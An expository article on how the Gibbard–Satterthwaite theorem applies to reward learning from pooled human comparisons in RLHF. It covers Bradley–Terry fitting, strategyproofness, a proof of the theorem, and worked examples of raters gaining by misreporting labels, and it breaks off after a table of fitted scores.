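# The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and reward learning from pooled human comparisons

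## How raters' comparisons become one reward model, and what counts as misreporting

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it when they cannot define a good answer but people can recognise one. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as now one part of post-training, the work developers do on a language model after it has learned to predict text. The other main parts are instruction tuning, which teaches the model to answer in the right format, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

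People often disagree about which answer is better, but the usual procedure combines their judgements into a single score per answer. That makes RLHF a way of reaching a collective decision, which is the subject of voting theory. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that a rule choosing among three or more outcomes either lets some voter gain by misreporting or leaves the choice to one voter. Applying their theorem to RLHF takes care, because the training procedure's inputs and outputs only partly resemble those of an election.

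### One prompt through the pipeline

In one of Lambert's example prompts, a user is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. The language model produces several responses. Response A is warm and supportive, and response C is blunt (practise, get some sleep, stop overthinking it). Suppose that response B is a bare numbered plan. The developer shows pairs of responses to raters, who mark the better one in each pair. Raters may be contracted professionals or, in the setting of *Users as Annotators* (2025), ordinary anonymous users. The label is binary, so it records which response won but not by how much.

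Some developers collect rankings instead. Raters for InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) ranked four to nine responses to a prompt at a time, because this yields comparisons faster. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that developers often convert such rankings into pairwise labels, so the data end up in the same form either way.

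Next comes the reward model, a function that gives each response a numerical score. Nobody observes scores directly, so developers have to assume some link between scores and labels. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r_A and r_B are the two responses' scores and σ is the logistic function. If the scores are equal, each response has an even chance of being preferred. A response that scores 1 point higher has about a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has about a 95% chance. The probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them, and the InstructGPT team had to fix the zero point by convention.

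Fitting the reward model means finding the scores under which the collected labels are most probable. For each label, take the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the actual winner, and add these up:

L(r) = Σ log σ(r_winner − r_loser)

The pooled fit is the reward model that maximises L when the sum runs over all raters' labels. The formula has one set of scores, r, and no symbol for which rater gave each label.

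Suppose three raters each compare all three pairs. Two prefer A to B to C, and the third prefers C to B to A. Every pair then splits two to one, and out of six comparisons each, A wins four, B three and C two. The likelihood peaks at scores of about 0.47 for A, 0 for B and −0.47 for C, if we set the average to zero. We would get the same scores if the raters did not disagree and each, when asked repeatedly, wavered two to one on every pair. A typical dataset holds only prompts, responses and labels, so we can't use it to tell these cases apart. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a common abstraction treats disagreement between raters as noise around one fixed preference.

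The last step trains the policy, which is the system's rule for choosing responses, possibly with chance. Training pushes the policy towards high-scoring responses and penalises it for drifting far from the model it started as. For a policy that can take any form, Halpern and colleagues give the solution as

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · e^(β r(x, y))

where x is the prompt, y a response, π_base the starting model and β the strength of the push. If the starting model was equally likely to give A, B or C, then β = 1 yields A about 50% of the time, B 31% and C 19%. With β = 5 the figures are roughly 90%, 9% and 1%. The labels and the scores are identical in both cases. Halpern and colleagues warn for this reason that errors which look minor in the reward model can become large ones in the policy.

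### The correspondence with voting

The textbook setting has a set of voters, a set of at least three alternatives, and a social choice function, which takes every voter's ranking and returns one alternative. The chapter *Aggregation*, from a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, explains this setting for readers in machine learning.

| Voting | Reward learning | Where the match is loose |
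|---|---|---|
| Voter | Rater | Raters are a sample, not always a representative one |
| Candidate | Response | The number of possible responses has no limit |
| Ballot | All the labels that one rater gives | They cover a few pairs and may contradict each other |
| Voting rule | Fitting and policy training together | The result is a policy, which may choose by chance and must handle new prompts |

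Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, discuss the differences between voting and RLHF at length. One is that a textbook voter ranks all the candidates, whereas a rater sees a small subset of responses, and only a few raters see any given response. A rater's influence therefore depends partly on which pairs the developer happens to show her.

Labels also need not be transitive. A rater who compares pairs on different days may well prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle that no ranking can contain. A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when no member's preferences do. If one rater ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then a two-to-one majority favours A over B, B over C, and C over A. No list of scores can reproduce these majorities. The pooled fit gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts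 an even split on every pair, although two of the three raters agree on each one.

An election only decides among the candidates on the ballot, but a reward model has to score responses to prompts that no rater has seen. Theorists usually handle this with a linear reward r(x, y) = ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩, where the feature map φ(x, y) is a fixed list of numbers describing each response and the reward is their sum weighted by θ. A rater's label on the presentation prompt can then change the weight on warmth, which changes the scores of responses to unrelated prompts.

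Dai and Fleisig conclude that strategyproofness, the guarantee that nobody gains by misreporting, is "a less pressing concern" in this setting because the number of alternatives is very large and the output is a scoring rule instead of a winner. The second reason looks weak. Halpern and colleagues stress that the learned reward matters only through the policy it produces, and Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that raters care about the final policy and not about the estimated scores. A rater can care about which responses the system gives, just as a voter cares about who takes office. The size of the response space is a better reason. It may make a misreport that benefits the rater harder to find, but it doesn't rule one out.

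### Utility, welfare and strategyproofness

Write i for a rater and u_i(x, y) for how much response y to prompt x is worth to her. Her utility from a policy π is the average of this over the prompts the system meets and the responses it gives:

J_i(π) = E[u_i(x, y)], with x drawn from the prompts and y from π(· | x)

Social welfare is the average over all k raters:

W(π) = (1/k) Σ_i J_i(π)

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the raters are representative of the population the system should serve. Without that assumption, W measures how well the system suits its raters, which could differ considerably from how well it suits its users.

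In the example above, suppose each rater values her favourite response at 1, the middle one at ½ and the last at 0. Under the policy with β = 5, the two raters who favour A get about 0.95 each, the rater who favours C gets about 0.05, and social welfare is about 0.65. The analysis of strategic labelling assumes that some raters have this kind of stake in the result.

Now let D_i be the labels that rater i gives when she is honest, D′_i the labels she gives under some other strategy, and D_others the labels of everyone else. Let π(D_i, D_others) be the policy that training produces from all of them. The procedure is strategyproof if, for every rater, every D_others and every alternative strategy,

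E[J_i(π(D_i, D_others))] ≥ E[J_i(π(D′_i, D_others))]

The expectation averages over chance in the rater's own labels. Honesty must do at least as well as any alternative whatever labels the other raters submit, including dishonest ones, so a rater never needs to guess what the others will submit. Economists call honesty a weakly dominant strategy when this holds.

A procedure is ε-strategyproof if the inequality holds after we subtract ε from the right-hand side, so that no rater can gain more than ε in utility by misreporting. On the scale of the example, ε = 0.01 means that a rater can gain at most a hundredth of the difference in utility between her worst and best outcomes. Whether raters would misreport for so small a gain is an empirical question.

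Strategyproofness alone is easy to achieve. A procedure that ignores every label and always serves response B is strategyproof, because no report changes the outcome. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, therefore also require unanimity: if all raters have the same preferences, the procedure must choose what is best by those preferences. Their raters report a full vector of preference weights rather than pairwise labels, and nothing is estimated from data, so their guarantees concern only how a procedure combines preferences once it has them. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead study the whole process of learning a policy from a finite set of labels, where estimation errors can themselves create a reason to misreport.

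### Two meanings of honest labelling

All of this presupposes that we know what D_i is, and there are two candidates.

In the everyday sense, an honest rater always marks the response she prefers, just as an honest ballot in voting theory gives the voter's true ranking. An honest rater who prefers A to C therefore marks A every time, whether she likes it slightly better or enormously better.

Kleine Buening and colleagues define misreporting differently. In their model, each rater has true weights θ_i and is honest if she samples her labels from the Bradley–Terry probabilities those weights imply. If A's reward under θ_i is 1 higher than C's, an honest rater picks A in about 73% of such comparisons and C in the other 27%. She misreports if she samples from the probabilities implied by some other weights θ′_i. The pairs she compares are fixed, so she can change only the labels.

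The two meanings can conflict. If the rater with a lead of 1 marks A every time she compares it with C, she is honest by the everyday standard but exaggerating by the sampling standard, because her labels match those of somebody for whom A leads C by a very wide margin. Even if her weights were tripled, making the lead 3, she would mark A in only about 95% of those comparisons.

Kleine Buening and colleagues say they define honesty in this unnatural way to separate strategy from the correction of noise. Suppose the rater's sampled label comes out as C, against her actual preference, and she changes it to A. She may be manipulating the system or just fixing a slip, and the label looks the same in both cases. The researchers avoid having to decide which it is by letting raters choose only the distribution of their labels, before any sampling happens.

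Social welfare depends on how strongly raters feel, but a single label shows only which option a rater prefers. If raters behave as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the frequencies of their labels also show strength, but a rater can then overstate her preference by shifting those frequencies. Wojtowicz and colleagues obtain one family of strategyproof rules by deliberately discarding strength. Each rater contributes only a direction on each comparison the deployed system will face, so she cannot exaggerate how strongly she feels, but the developer loses information that would help maximise welfare.

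### Noise, carelessness and sabotage

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists raters who may be "inattentive, strategic, ideologically motivated", or selected by how the platform recruits. Labels can mislead for several reasons, but only some of these raters misreport in the strategic sense. A strategic rater prefers some policies to others, and she gives labels that differ from her honest ones because she expects them to lead to a policy she likes better.

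Noise is the mildest case, and the Bradley–Terry model already allows for it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that a rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that is worth training on. They worry about raters who have no preference and answer only because the task requires it, or who make one up on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. These raters need not be trying to steer the result, and a rater without a preference has none to misreport. Disagreement about the instructions isn't misreporting either. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, they will honestly label the presentation prompt differently.

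Carelessness responds to incentives, but the incentive concerns the rater's own time. A rater who clicks at random to finish sooner may not care what happens to the policy. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, model effort and truthfulness as separate parts of a rater's strategy.

Sabotage is closer to strategic misreporting, but Kleine Buening and colleagues carefully distinguish the two. Work on sabotage typically assumes that an adversary has corrupted some fraction of the data and looks for a method that learns well anyway. For example, Bukharin et al. (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat bad labels as outliers and prove that their method can identify them and recover the underlying reward, provided that the number of outliers grows more slowly than the dataset. A strategic rater wants a policy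 that suits her, so a developer can remove her reason to misreport by using a strategyproof procedure. That guarantee doesn't cover someone who simply wants the system to fail.

Outlier detection is a poor defence against strategic raters. In the model of Kleine Buening and colleagues, a strategic rater draws her labels from a Bradley–Terry model with the weights θ′_i in place of her own. A developer who does not already know her preferences cannot distinguish her data from those of an honest rater whose true weights are θ′_i.

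## The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and why it holds

A developer who can't tell strategic raters from honest ones might look for a procedure under which no rater ever gains by misreporting. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, very few such procedures exist once three or more outcomes are possible.

Under the Borda count, a voter can sometimes get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking. Each voter ranks the candidates, and with four candidates a first place earns 3 points, a second place 2, a third place 1 and a last place 0. In an example from lecture slides by Shah, two voters rank the candidates B, A, C, D and a third ranks them A, B, C, D. Honest ballots give B 8 points and A 7, so B wins. If the third voter moves B to the bottom of her ballot, B drops to 6 points and A wins with 7. She prefers this result, and she got it only by lowering B, since she had already ranked A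 first on her honest ballot.

### The exact statement

Each of n raters reports a strict ranking of the responses, from best to worst without ties. A rule f takes all n rankings and returns one response. A response is attainable if f returns it for at least one combination of rankings.

Let f be a deterministic rule that accepts every combination of strict rankings and has at least three attainable outcomes. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if f is strategyproof, then it is a dictatorship, meaning that it always returns one fixed rater's favourite attainable outcome.

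Conversely, no rater can gain by misreporting under a dictatorship, because the dictator gets her favourite by reporting honestly and nobody else's report changes the outcome.

Gibbard (1977) restates the result in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*. Any deterministic rule that picks a single winner from rankings is manipulable, is dictatorial, or has at most two possible outcomes. He adds that this remains true when voters may report ties. A rule counts as manipulable if there is even one combination of rankings at which one voter could gain by misreporting their own. The theorem doesn't establish how common such combinations are or how large the gain is.

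The theorem's threshold of three counts only outcomes the rule can return. If a developer asks raters to rank a thousand responses but the rule can return only two of them, the theorem does not apply. It does apply if the rule can return three, even if the other 997 can never be chosen.

Textbooks often assume unanimity instead. For example, *Lecture 2* (Demuynck, 2026) assumes at least three alternatives and a unanimous rule. The two conditions are nearly equivalent here. A unanimous rule can return any response, since it returns whichever one all the raters rank first, and a strategyproof rule is always unanimous over its attainable outcomes.

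Suppose two raters each rank three responses. Each rater has 6 possible rankings, which makes 36 combinations. A rule assigns one of the three responses to each combination, so there are 3^36 possible rules, or about 150 quadrillion. The theorem implies that only two of the rules that can return all three responses are strategyproof. One always picks the first rater's top choice, and the other always picks the second rater's.

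### Where the theorem came from

People knew about strategic voting long before anyone proved a theorem about it. Menton and Singh (2018), in *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions*, recount a murder trial in the Roman senate in about 105 CE. The senators were split among acquittal, banishment and death, and Pliny the Younger led the acquittal bloc, which was the largest by a small margin. The usual procedure of voting first on guilt and then on punishment would probably have led to banishment. Pliny persuaded the senate to hold a single three-way vote, arguing that this suited the principle of voting by one's true preferences. Senators who wanted the death penalty then voted for banishment because they feared an acquittal. Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the Borda count in the 18th century, dismissed the problem by saying he intended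 his scheme only for honest men.

The theorem began as a conjecture. In a 1961 paper on majority voting, the philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Robin Farquharson wrote that it was "unlikely that there is any voting procedure in which it can never be advantageous" to vote strategically. Salles, who quotes the paper in *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting*, remarks that they made this conjecture in passing, in the paper's first pages. Menton and Singh also point to the economist William Vickrey, who in 1960 had linked immunity to strategic voting with the conditions in Arrow's theorem, the earlier impossibility result on combining individual rankings into a group ranking.

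Gibbard, a philosopher, published the first proof in *Econometrica* in 1973. Satterthwaite, an economist, had proved the same result in his doctoral dissertation. *Mark Allen Satterthwaite* (Eichinger, 2009) dates his doctorate from the University of Wisconsin to 1973. He released a working paper, *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions* (Satterthwaite, 1974), in October 1974 and published the journal version in 1975. According to Gibbard, the two men worked independently and their proofs are quite different, though both rely on Arrow's theorem. Several later proofs do not use it.

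### A proof for two raters

One of these direct proofs is short enough to give in full. Barberà and Peleg (1990) present it in *Strategy-proof voting schemes with continuous preferences* and suggest it for classroom use. Their paper extends the result to continuous preferences over infinitely many alternatives. With finitely many alternatives, their theorem coincides with the original.

Take two raters, Ana and Ben, and a strategyproof rule f with at least three attainable outcomes. The proof looks at what Ben can bring about once Ana has submitted her ranking. If she reports P, Ben's option set is

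O(P) = { f(P, Q) : Q is any ranking Ben could report }

Ben can get any outcome in O(P), and no others, by choosing a suitable report. Barberà notes in *Strategy-proof rules for the choice of multiattribute alternatives* that a rule is strategyproof exactly when honesty always gives every rater the best outcome in her option set. If Ben's honest report gave him anything worse, he could submit the report that leads to the better outcome. We can therefore predict what an honest Ben gets once we know O(P).

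In what follows, A, B and C stand for any three attainable outcomes, and "favourite" means favourite among the attainable ones.

We first prove unanimity. Suppose Ana and Ben both put A first. Since A is attainable, f returns A for some pair of rankings, P* and Q*. If we replace P* with Ana's ranking, the outcome must still be A, because otherwise Ana could report P* and get her favourite. If we then replace Q* with Ben's ranking, the outcome must remain A for the same reason. So f returns A whenever both raters put it first.

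The response Ana ranks first is therefore always in Ben's option set, because Ben can rank it first too, and f then returns it.

Next, Ben's option set depends only on which response Ana puts first. Suppose two rankings P and P′ both have A on top, but C is in O(P) and not in O(P′). Let Ben rank C first and A second. If Ana reports P, Ben gets C. If she reports P′, C is unavailable and he gets A, which is in both option sets. If P is Ana's true ranking, honesty gives her C, but reporting P′ gives her A, her favourite. A strategyproof rule can't allow this, so the two option sets must be identical. We write O(A) for the option set Ben faces whenever Ana puts A first.

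This set contains either A alone or every attainable outcome. Suppose Ben can get B but not C when Ana puts A first. The order of Ana's other responses doesn't affect Ben's options, so we can let her true ranking be A, then C, then B. If Ben ranks C first and B second, he gets B because he can't get C. But if Ana also reports C first, unanimity gives C. She prefers C to B, so she gains by misreporting. Ben therefore can't have partial control.

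In the remaining case, Ben has no choice when Ana puts A first and a free choice when she puts B first. Let Ana's true ranking be B, A, C, and let Ben rank C first. If Ana is honest, Ben can get anything and takes C. If she puts A first, his only option is A, and she gets her second choice instead of her third. Lying helps her again, so the rule can't switch between the two kinds of option set.

That leaves two cases. If Ben's only option is always Ana's favourite, Ana is a dictator. If his options always include everything attainable, he always gets his own favourite, so he is the dictator.

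### More than two raters

Demuynck extends the theorem to larger groups by induction, following a 2001 proof by the economist Arunava Sen. We assume that the theorem holds for n − 1 raters and prove it for n.

Treat Ana and Ben as a bloc that submits one ranking, which the rule counts twice. This turns f into a rule g for n − 1 participants:

g(P, P₃, …, Pₙ) = f(P, P, P₃, …, Pₙ)

If f is unanimous, so is g. To see that g is also strategyproof, suppose the bloc's true ranking is P but its members switch their reports to P′ one at a time. Since f is strategyproof, Ana's switch can't lead to an outcome ranked higher in P, and neither can Ben's switch after hers. The bloc therefore can't gain by misreporting. Since g is unanimous and strategyproof, it must have a dictator by assumption.

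Suppose first that the dictator of g is somebody outside the bloc, say Carl, whose favourite is A. We must check that he still controls f when Ana and Ben disagree. Suppose instead that f returns some other option B when Ana reports P and Ben reports Q. If both report P, the outcome is A, because Carl controls f whenever their reports agree. Ben could change that outcome to B by reporting Q, so P must rank A above B, or Ben would gain by misreporting when his true ranking is P. But when Ana reports P and Ben reports Q, Ana could change the outcome from B to A by also reporting Q. By the same reasoning, P must rank B above A, which is a contradiction.

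Now suppose the bloc is the dictator of g. Fix everybody else's reports, and f becomes a two-rater rule for Ana and Ben. This rule is strategyproof and unanimous, so by the two-rater proof, one of them is its dictator. The dictator must be the same person whatever the others report. Otherwise some other rater, say Dana, could transfer control from Ana to Ben by changing her report. Suppose Dana truly prefers A to B, Ana's favourite is B and Ben's is A. An honest report from Dana would leave Ana in control and produce B, so Dana would do better with a false report that puts Ben in control and produces A. Since f is strategyproof, this can't happen, so either Ana or Ben is a dictator over the whole group.

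### What happens without each condition

With only two attainable outcomes, majority voting is strategyproof. A rater who votes for her less preferred outcome either changes nothing or moves the result towards that outcome. A rule that serves A only if at least two-thirds of raters prefer it is also strategyproof. Some two-outcome rules are not strategyproof. For example, if a rule serves A when an odd number of raters prefer it and B otherwise, an extra vote for A can change the result from A to B.

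The proof stops working when there are only two outcomes, and the option sets show why. Under a rule that serves A unless Ana and Ben both prefer B, Ben's only option is A if Ana reports A, but he can get either if she reports B. The proof rules out this switch when there are three outcomes, because Ben might then pick a third outcome that Ana likes less than A, which gives her a reason to misreport. Here, the worst Ben can pick after Ana honestly reports B is A, which she would also get by reporting A, so she gains nothing by lying.

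The two-outcome exception has some practical use. If a developer has trained two policies and asks raters to vote on which one to deploy, the raters have no reason to vote falsely. This protection is lost if the same votes also help determine which two policies reach the final choice, because the whole procedure then has more than two possible outcomes.

The theorem needs a condition on attainable outcomes to rule out the procedure that ignores every label and always serves the same response.

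A dictatorship in reward learning would mean that the developer trains on one rater's preferences and discards everyone else's labels. The other raters may still have some influence if that rater is indifferent between some responses. Gibbard describes a serial dictatorship, in which a "prime henchman" chooses among the responses that the dictator likes equally well. Neither of them can gain by misreporting. Raters are probably indifferent between many pairs of similar responses, so the henchman could decide a fair amount, but he can never overrule the dictator's preferences.

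The theorem covers rules that always return a single winner, called "resolute" rules in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*. Gibbard argued that asking whether a rule with tied outcomes is manipulable makes no sense until we know how the ties will be broken. A developer whose reward model gives two responses equal scores still has to serve one of them, and the method for choosing it is part of the rule. If that method is a coin toss, the rule is not deterministic, and this form of the theorem doesn't cover it.

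The proof also assumes that Ana and Ben can hold any ranking a step requires, so a step may fail if some rankings never occur among raters.

### Labels and ratings instead of rankings

The theorem's relevance to reward learning may not be obvious, because the theorem is about rankings, while raters mostly label pairs and some platforms ask for a score or a thumbs-up instead.

Gibbard's 1973 result was more general and covers all of these formats. Menton and Singh explain that he worked with what he called a game form, in which each participant picks a message from some set and a function turns the combination of messages into an outcome. A message could be a ranking, a list of ratings or a set of pairwise labels, and different raters can choose from different sets of messages. If the developer always serves the highest-scoring response to a prompt, then reward fitting and policy training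 together make up such a function for that prompt.

Honesty has no obvious meaning when messages can be arbitrary, so Gibbard's definition doesn't use it. A game form is straightforward if every rater has a dominant message for every ranking she might hold. A dominant message does at least as well for her as any other, whatever the other raters send. Gibbard proved that every straightforward game form with at least three attainable outcomes has a dictator, a rater who can force any attainable outcome by sending the right message.

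We can derive this from the theorem about rankings. Suppose a game form is straightforward, and an assistant asks each rater for her ranking and then sends the message that is dominant for that ranking. This procedure is a rule that takes rankings and returns a response. The rule is strategyproof because a rater who reports a false ranking only makes the assistant send a message that is no better for her.

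The new rule can also return every outcome that the original game form could. Suppose a set of messages leads to an outcome A, and A is every rater's favourite. If we replace the messages one at a time with each rater's dominant message, the outcome stays at A, because a dominant message does at least as well for its rater as the one it replaces, and every rater likes A best. The new rule therefore has at least three attainable outcomes, so one rater must be its dictator.

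The dictator's dominant message for a ranking with A on top also forces A in the original game form. Suppose some messages from the others led to B instead. If B were the favourite of all the others, replacing their messages with their dominant ones would leave the outcome at B, by the same reasoning as before. But the dictator's favourite is A, so this contradicts her being a dictator.

Pairwise labels give raters many more possible messages than rankings do. With three responses there are three pairs and 2³ = 8 ways to label them. Six of these match a ranking and the other two are cycles. With nine responses there are 36 pairs and about 69 billion ways to label them, but only 362,880 rankings. The extra messages give a strategic rater more ways to misreport, and they don't help make the procedure strategyproof, because the derivation places no condition on the form of the messages.

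Allowing some raters to have genuinely cyclical preferences doesn't avoid the theorem. Such a rater may have no favourite, and it's hard to say what would count as a gain for her. But a strategyproof procedure must also work for raters with consistent rankings, and the theorem already applies to them.

Ratings show why Gibbard's definition concerns dominant messages instead of lies. Suppose raters give a thumbs-up to as many of the three responses as they like, the developer serves the response with the most approvals, and ties go to the earlier letter. One rater prefers C to B and B to A. If three of the other raters approve only C and three approve only B, she should approve C alone. C then wins by 4 to 3, whereas B would win on a tie if she approved both. If three of the others approve only B and three approve only A, she should approve both C and B. B then wins by 4 to 3, whereas A would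 win on a tie if she approved C alone. Both messages fit her true ranking, so neither is plainly a lie, but her best choice depends on what the others do, and she would benefit from finding out.

Kleine Buening and colleagues' definition of honesty, in which a rater's labels are random samples, doesn't fit this framework as it stands. Gibbard's 1973 theorem assumes that the messages completely determine the outcome, but when a rater chooses a distribution of labels, the outcome depends partly on chance.

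### If every comparison has only two options

One might object that a rater never chooses among three responses at once. She sees two and marks the better one, and voting between two options is strategyproof. A dataset of comparisons would then be a large collection of two-way votes, and no rater would have a reason to lie in any of them.

A voter has no reason to lie when a majority vote decides between only two alternatives. In his 1977 paper, Gibbard considers a scheme that collects rankings, draws two alternatives at random and decides between them by majority vote, ignoring how voters ranked the others. A voter who falsely ranks y above x can change the result only if x and y are drawn and her vote swings the decision from x to y, which gives her the outcome she likes less. The theorem does not apply to this scheme because the scheme relies on chance.

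Reward learning combines the comparisons, which changes a rater's incentives. Menton and Singh give an example with the Borda count. A voter prefers Mike to Jeff and has no reason to misreport this when they are the only candidates. Then Ted, her favorite, enters the race. Mike is Ted's strongest opponent, so she may now do better by ranking Jeff above Mike. Her opinion of Jeff and Mike hasn't changed, but how she ranks them now affects Ted's chances.

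The same thing can happen when every rater gives a single label. Suppose fifteen raters each compare one pair of responses to the presentation prompt, with five raters per pair. B beats A by 3 to 2, and A beats C by 4 to 1. Four of the five raters comparing B with C have answered, and they favour B by 3 to 1. The fifth, who ranks A first, B second and C third, has yet to answer. The developer serves the response that wins the most of the fifteen comparisons and breaks ties in favour of the earlier letter.

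| Her label on B against C | Wins for A | Wins for B | Wins for C | Response served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (honest) | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| C (false) | 6 | 6 | 3 | A |

The false label gets her A, although she was never asked about A. The pooled fit also shifts toward A. B scores about 0.3 higher than A with her honest label, and the two scores are equal with the false one, even though the five labels that compare A with B directly are the same in both cases.

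Gibbard's theorem implies that some problem of this kind was bound to arise. A dictator needs a different message to force each attainable outcome, so with three attainable responses she needs at least three messages. A rater who labels one pair has only two, so nobody in this example could be a dictator. Any deterministic rule that can return all three responses must therefore leave at least one rater, for at least one ranking she might hold, without a label that is always best. Dividing the comparisons among many people stops any one of them from controlling the result, and for that reason the procedure can't be strategyproof.

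A developer could try to prevent a label comparing B with C from affecting the result between A and B by holding a separate majority vote on each pair. Salles points out that majority rule decides between two alternatives using only the voters' preferences over those two, whereas rules based on scores do not. But the developer still has to use the three results to choose which response to serve, and needs a fallback in case the majorities form a cycle.

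Suppose the fallback is to serve A. The majority prefers A to B and C to A, and the vote between B and C depends on one rater, who ranks A first, C second and B third. If she honestly marks C, then C beats both others and the developer serves it. If she marks B, the majorities form a cycle and the developer serves A, her favourite. A different fallback would remove this opportunity but create others. As long as the rule serves any response that beats both others, any of the three can be served and no single rater controls the outcome. Gibbard's theorem therefore applies whichever fallback the developer chooses.

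## Why a pooled Bradley–Terry fit can reward misreporting

Gibbard's theorem implies that some rater can gain by misreporting, but it doesn't show which labels she should change. We can work this out for the pooled fit because the scores depend on the labels in a simple way.

Suppose the developer always serves the highest-scoring response. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that a trained policy comes close to this only if the penalty for drifting from the starting model is negligible. If the policy still chooses partly at random, a false label changes the responses' probabilities instead of switching the winner.

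### The likelihood equations

Write w_jk for the number of comparisons in which response j beat response k, and n_jk for the number of times raters compared the two, whichever won. The quantity that the pooled fit maximises is then

L(r) = Σ [ w_jk log σ(r_j − r_k) + w_kj log σ(r_k − r_j) ], summed over all pairs

To find the maximum, we need the slope of L in each score. The slope of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), so each label in which j beat k adds 1 − σ(r_j − r_k) to the slope in r_j. This is the probability that the model gave to the opposite label, so surprising labels pull harder on the score than expected ones. Each label in which k beat j subtracts σ(r_j − r_k). Adding these up gives

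∂L/∂r_j = Σ_k [ w_jk − n_jk σ(r_j − r_k) ]

At the maximum the slope is zero for every response:

Σ_k w_jk = Σ_k n_jk σ(r_j − r_k)

The left side is the number of comparisons response j won. The right side is its expected number of wins under the model, given the scores. The best scores therefore make each response's expected wins equal its observed wins. L is concave, so it has no other peaks. If the comparisons link all the responses, the solution is unique once we fix the zero point.

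We can check this on the three raters from the presentation prompt. A won four comparisons, and the fitted scores were about 0.47 for A, 0 for B and −0.47 for C. These scores give A a 62% chance of beating B in a comparison and a 72% chance of beating C. With three comparisons of each pair, A's expected number of wins is 3 × 0.62 + 3 × 0.72, or about 4.

The equations for the Bradley–Terry scores contain each response's total wins but not which responses it beat. Two datasets with the same number of comparisons for each pair and the same win total for each response therefore produce identical scores, even if the majority prefers A to B in one and B to A in the other.

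### Fitted scores and the Borda count

Now suppose that raters compared every pair the same number of times, n. It helps to imagine that each response was also compared n times with itself and won half of those comparisons. This adds n/2 to both sides of every equation and changes nothing else. Writing W_j for the total wins of response j, we get

W_j + n/2 = n Σ_k σ(r_j − r_k), where k now runs over all responses, including j

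The right side is the same function of r_j for every response, and it increases with r_j. A response with more wins therefore has a higher score. A response's total wins against all the others is its Borda score, so the pooled fit ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, brought this result to RLHF as their Theorem 3.1. They study hidden context, their term for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or possibly the day of the week. They assume unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give each response any score.

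Halpern and colleagues trace the equation that sets observed wins equal to expected wins to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in a 1929 paper on calculating tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Ford independently in 1957. All four assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was true, but in RLHF it is usually false for the pool because raters disagree. A 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues on Borda voting and Zermelo's ranking method came closest to the modern form.

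Halpern and colleagues also prove a slightly more general version. If the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from the same distribution, the fit ranks responses by how often they beat a response drawn at random from that distribution. Responses that the developer samples more often therefore have more weight in the other responses' scores.

Siththaranjan and colleagues list an incentive to misreport among the main implications of their theorem, and one of them repeats the point in a talk, *Preference Learning in Alignment*. They don't prove it separately, but note that voters in a Borda count are known to have this incentive. For this they cite a 1998 paper by Dummett, who had conjectured the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem with a coauthor in 1961.

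Their theorem is about unlimited data, and if the labels come from an unlimited number of raters, no single rater has a noticeable effect. But the derivation above holds exactly for any finite number of labels, provided that every pair has the same number of comparisons and a finite solution exists. Under these conditions, a pooled fit with a limited number of raters gives them the same opportunities to misreport as the Borda count.

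A developer can't avoid this by switching to a different points system. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda is the only one a developer can compute from the share of raters who prefer each response in each pair. Suppose one rater ranks three responses B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B. Every pair is evenly split, just as it would be if the rankings were A, B, C and C, B, A. But A has two second places in the first case, and a first and a last place in the second. A rule that gave extra points for first places would give A different scores in the two cases, so the developer couldn't compute it from the pooled shares.

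### Five raters and two false labels

Suppose that five raters each compare all six pairs of four responses, and that they rank the responses as follows:

- Rater 1: A, B, C, D
- Rater 2: A, B, D, C
- Rater 3: D, A, B, C
- Rater 4: C, B, A, D
- Rater 5: B, A, C, D

If everybody labels honestly, A beats B by 3 to 2 and beats both C and D by 4 to 1. That gives A 11 wins, one more than B, so the developer serves A. The fifth rater prefers B and has already marked it above A, so she can't help B further on that pair. But she can mark A below C and D, although she prefers A to both.

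| Response | Wins (honest) | Fitted score (honest) | Wins (two false labels) | Fitted score (two false labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 0.82 | 9 | 0.32 |
| B | 10 | 0.58 | 10 | 0.54 |
| C | 5 | −0.58 | 6 | −0.32 |
| D | 4 | −0.82 | 5 | −0.54 |

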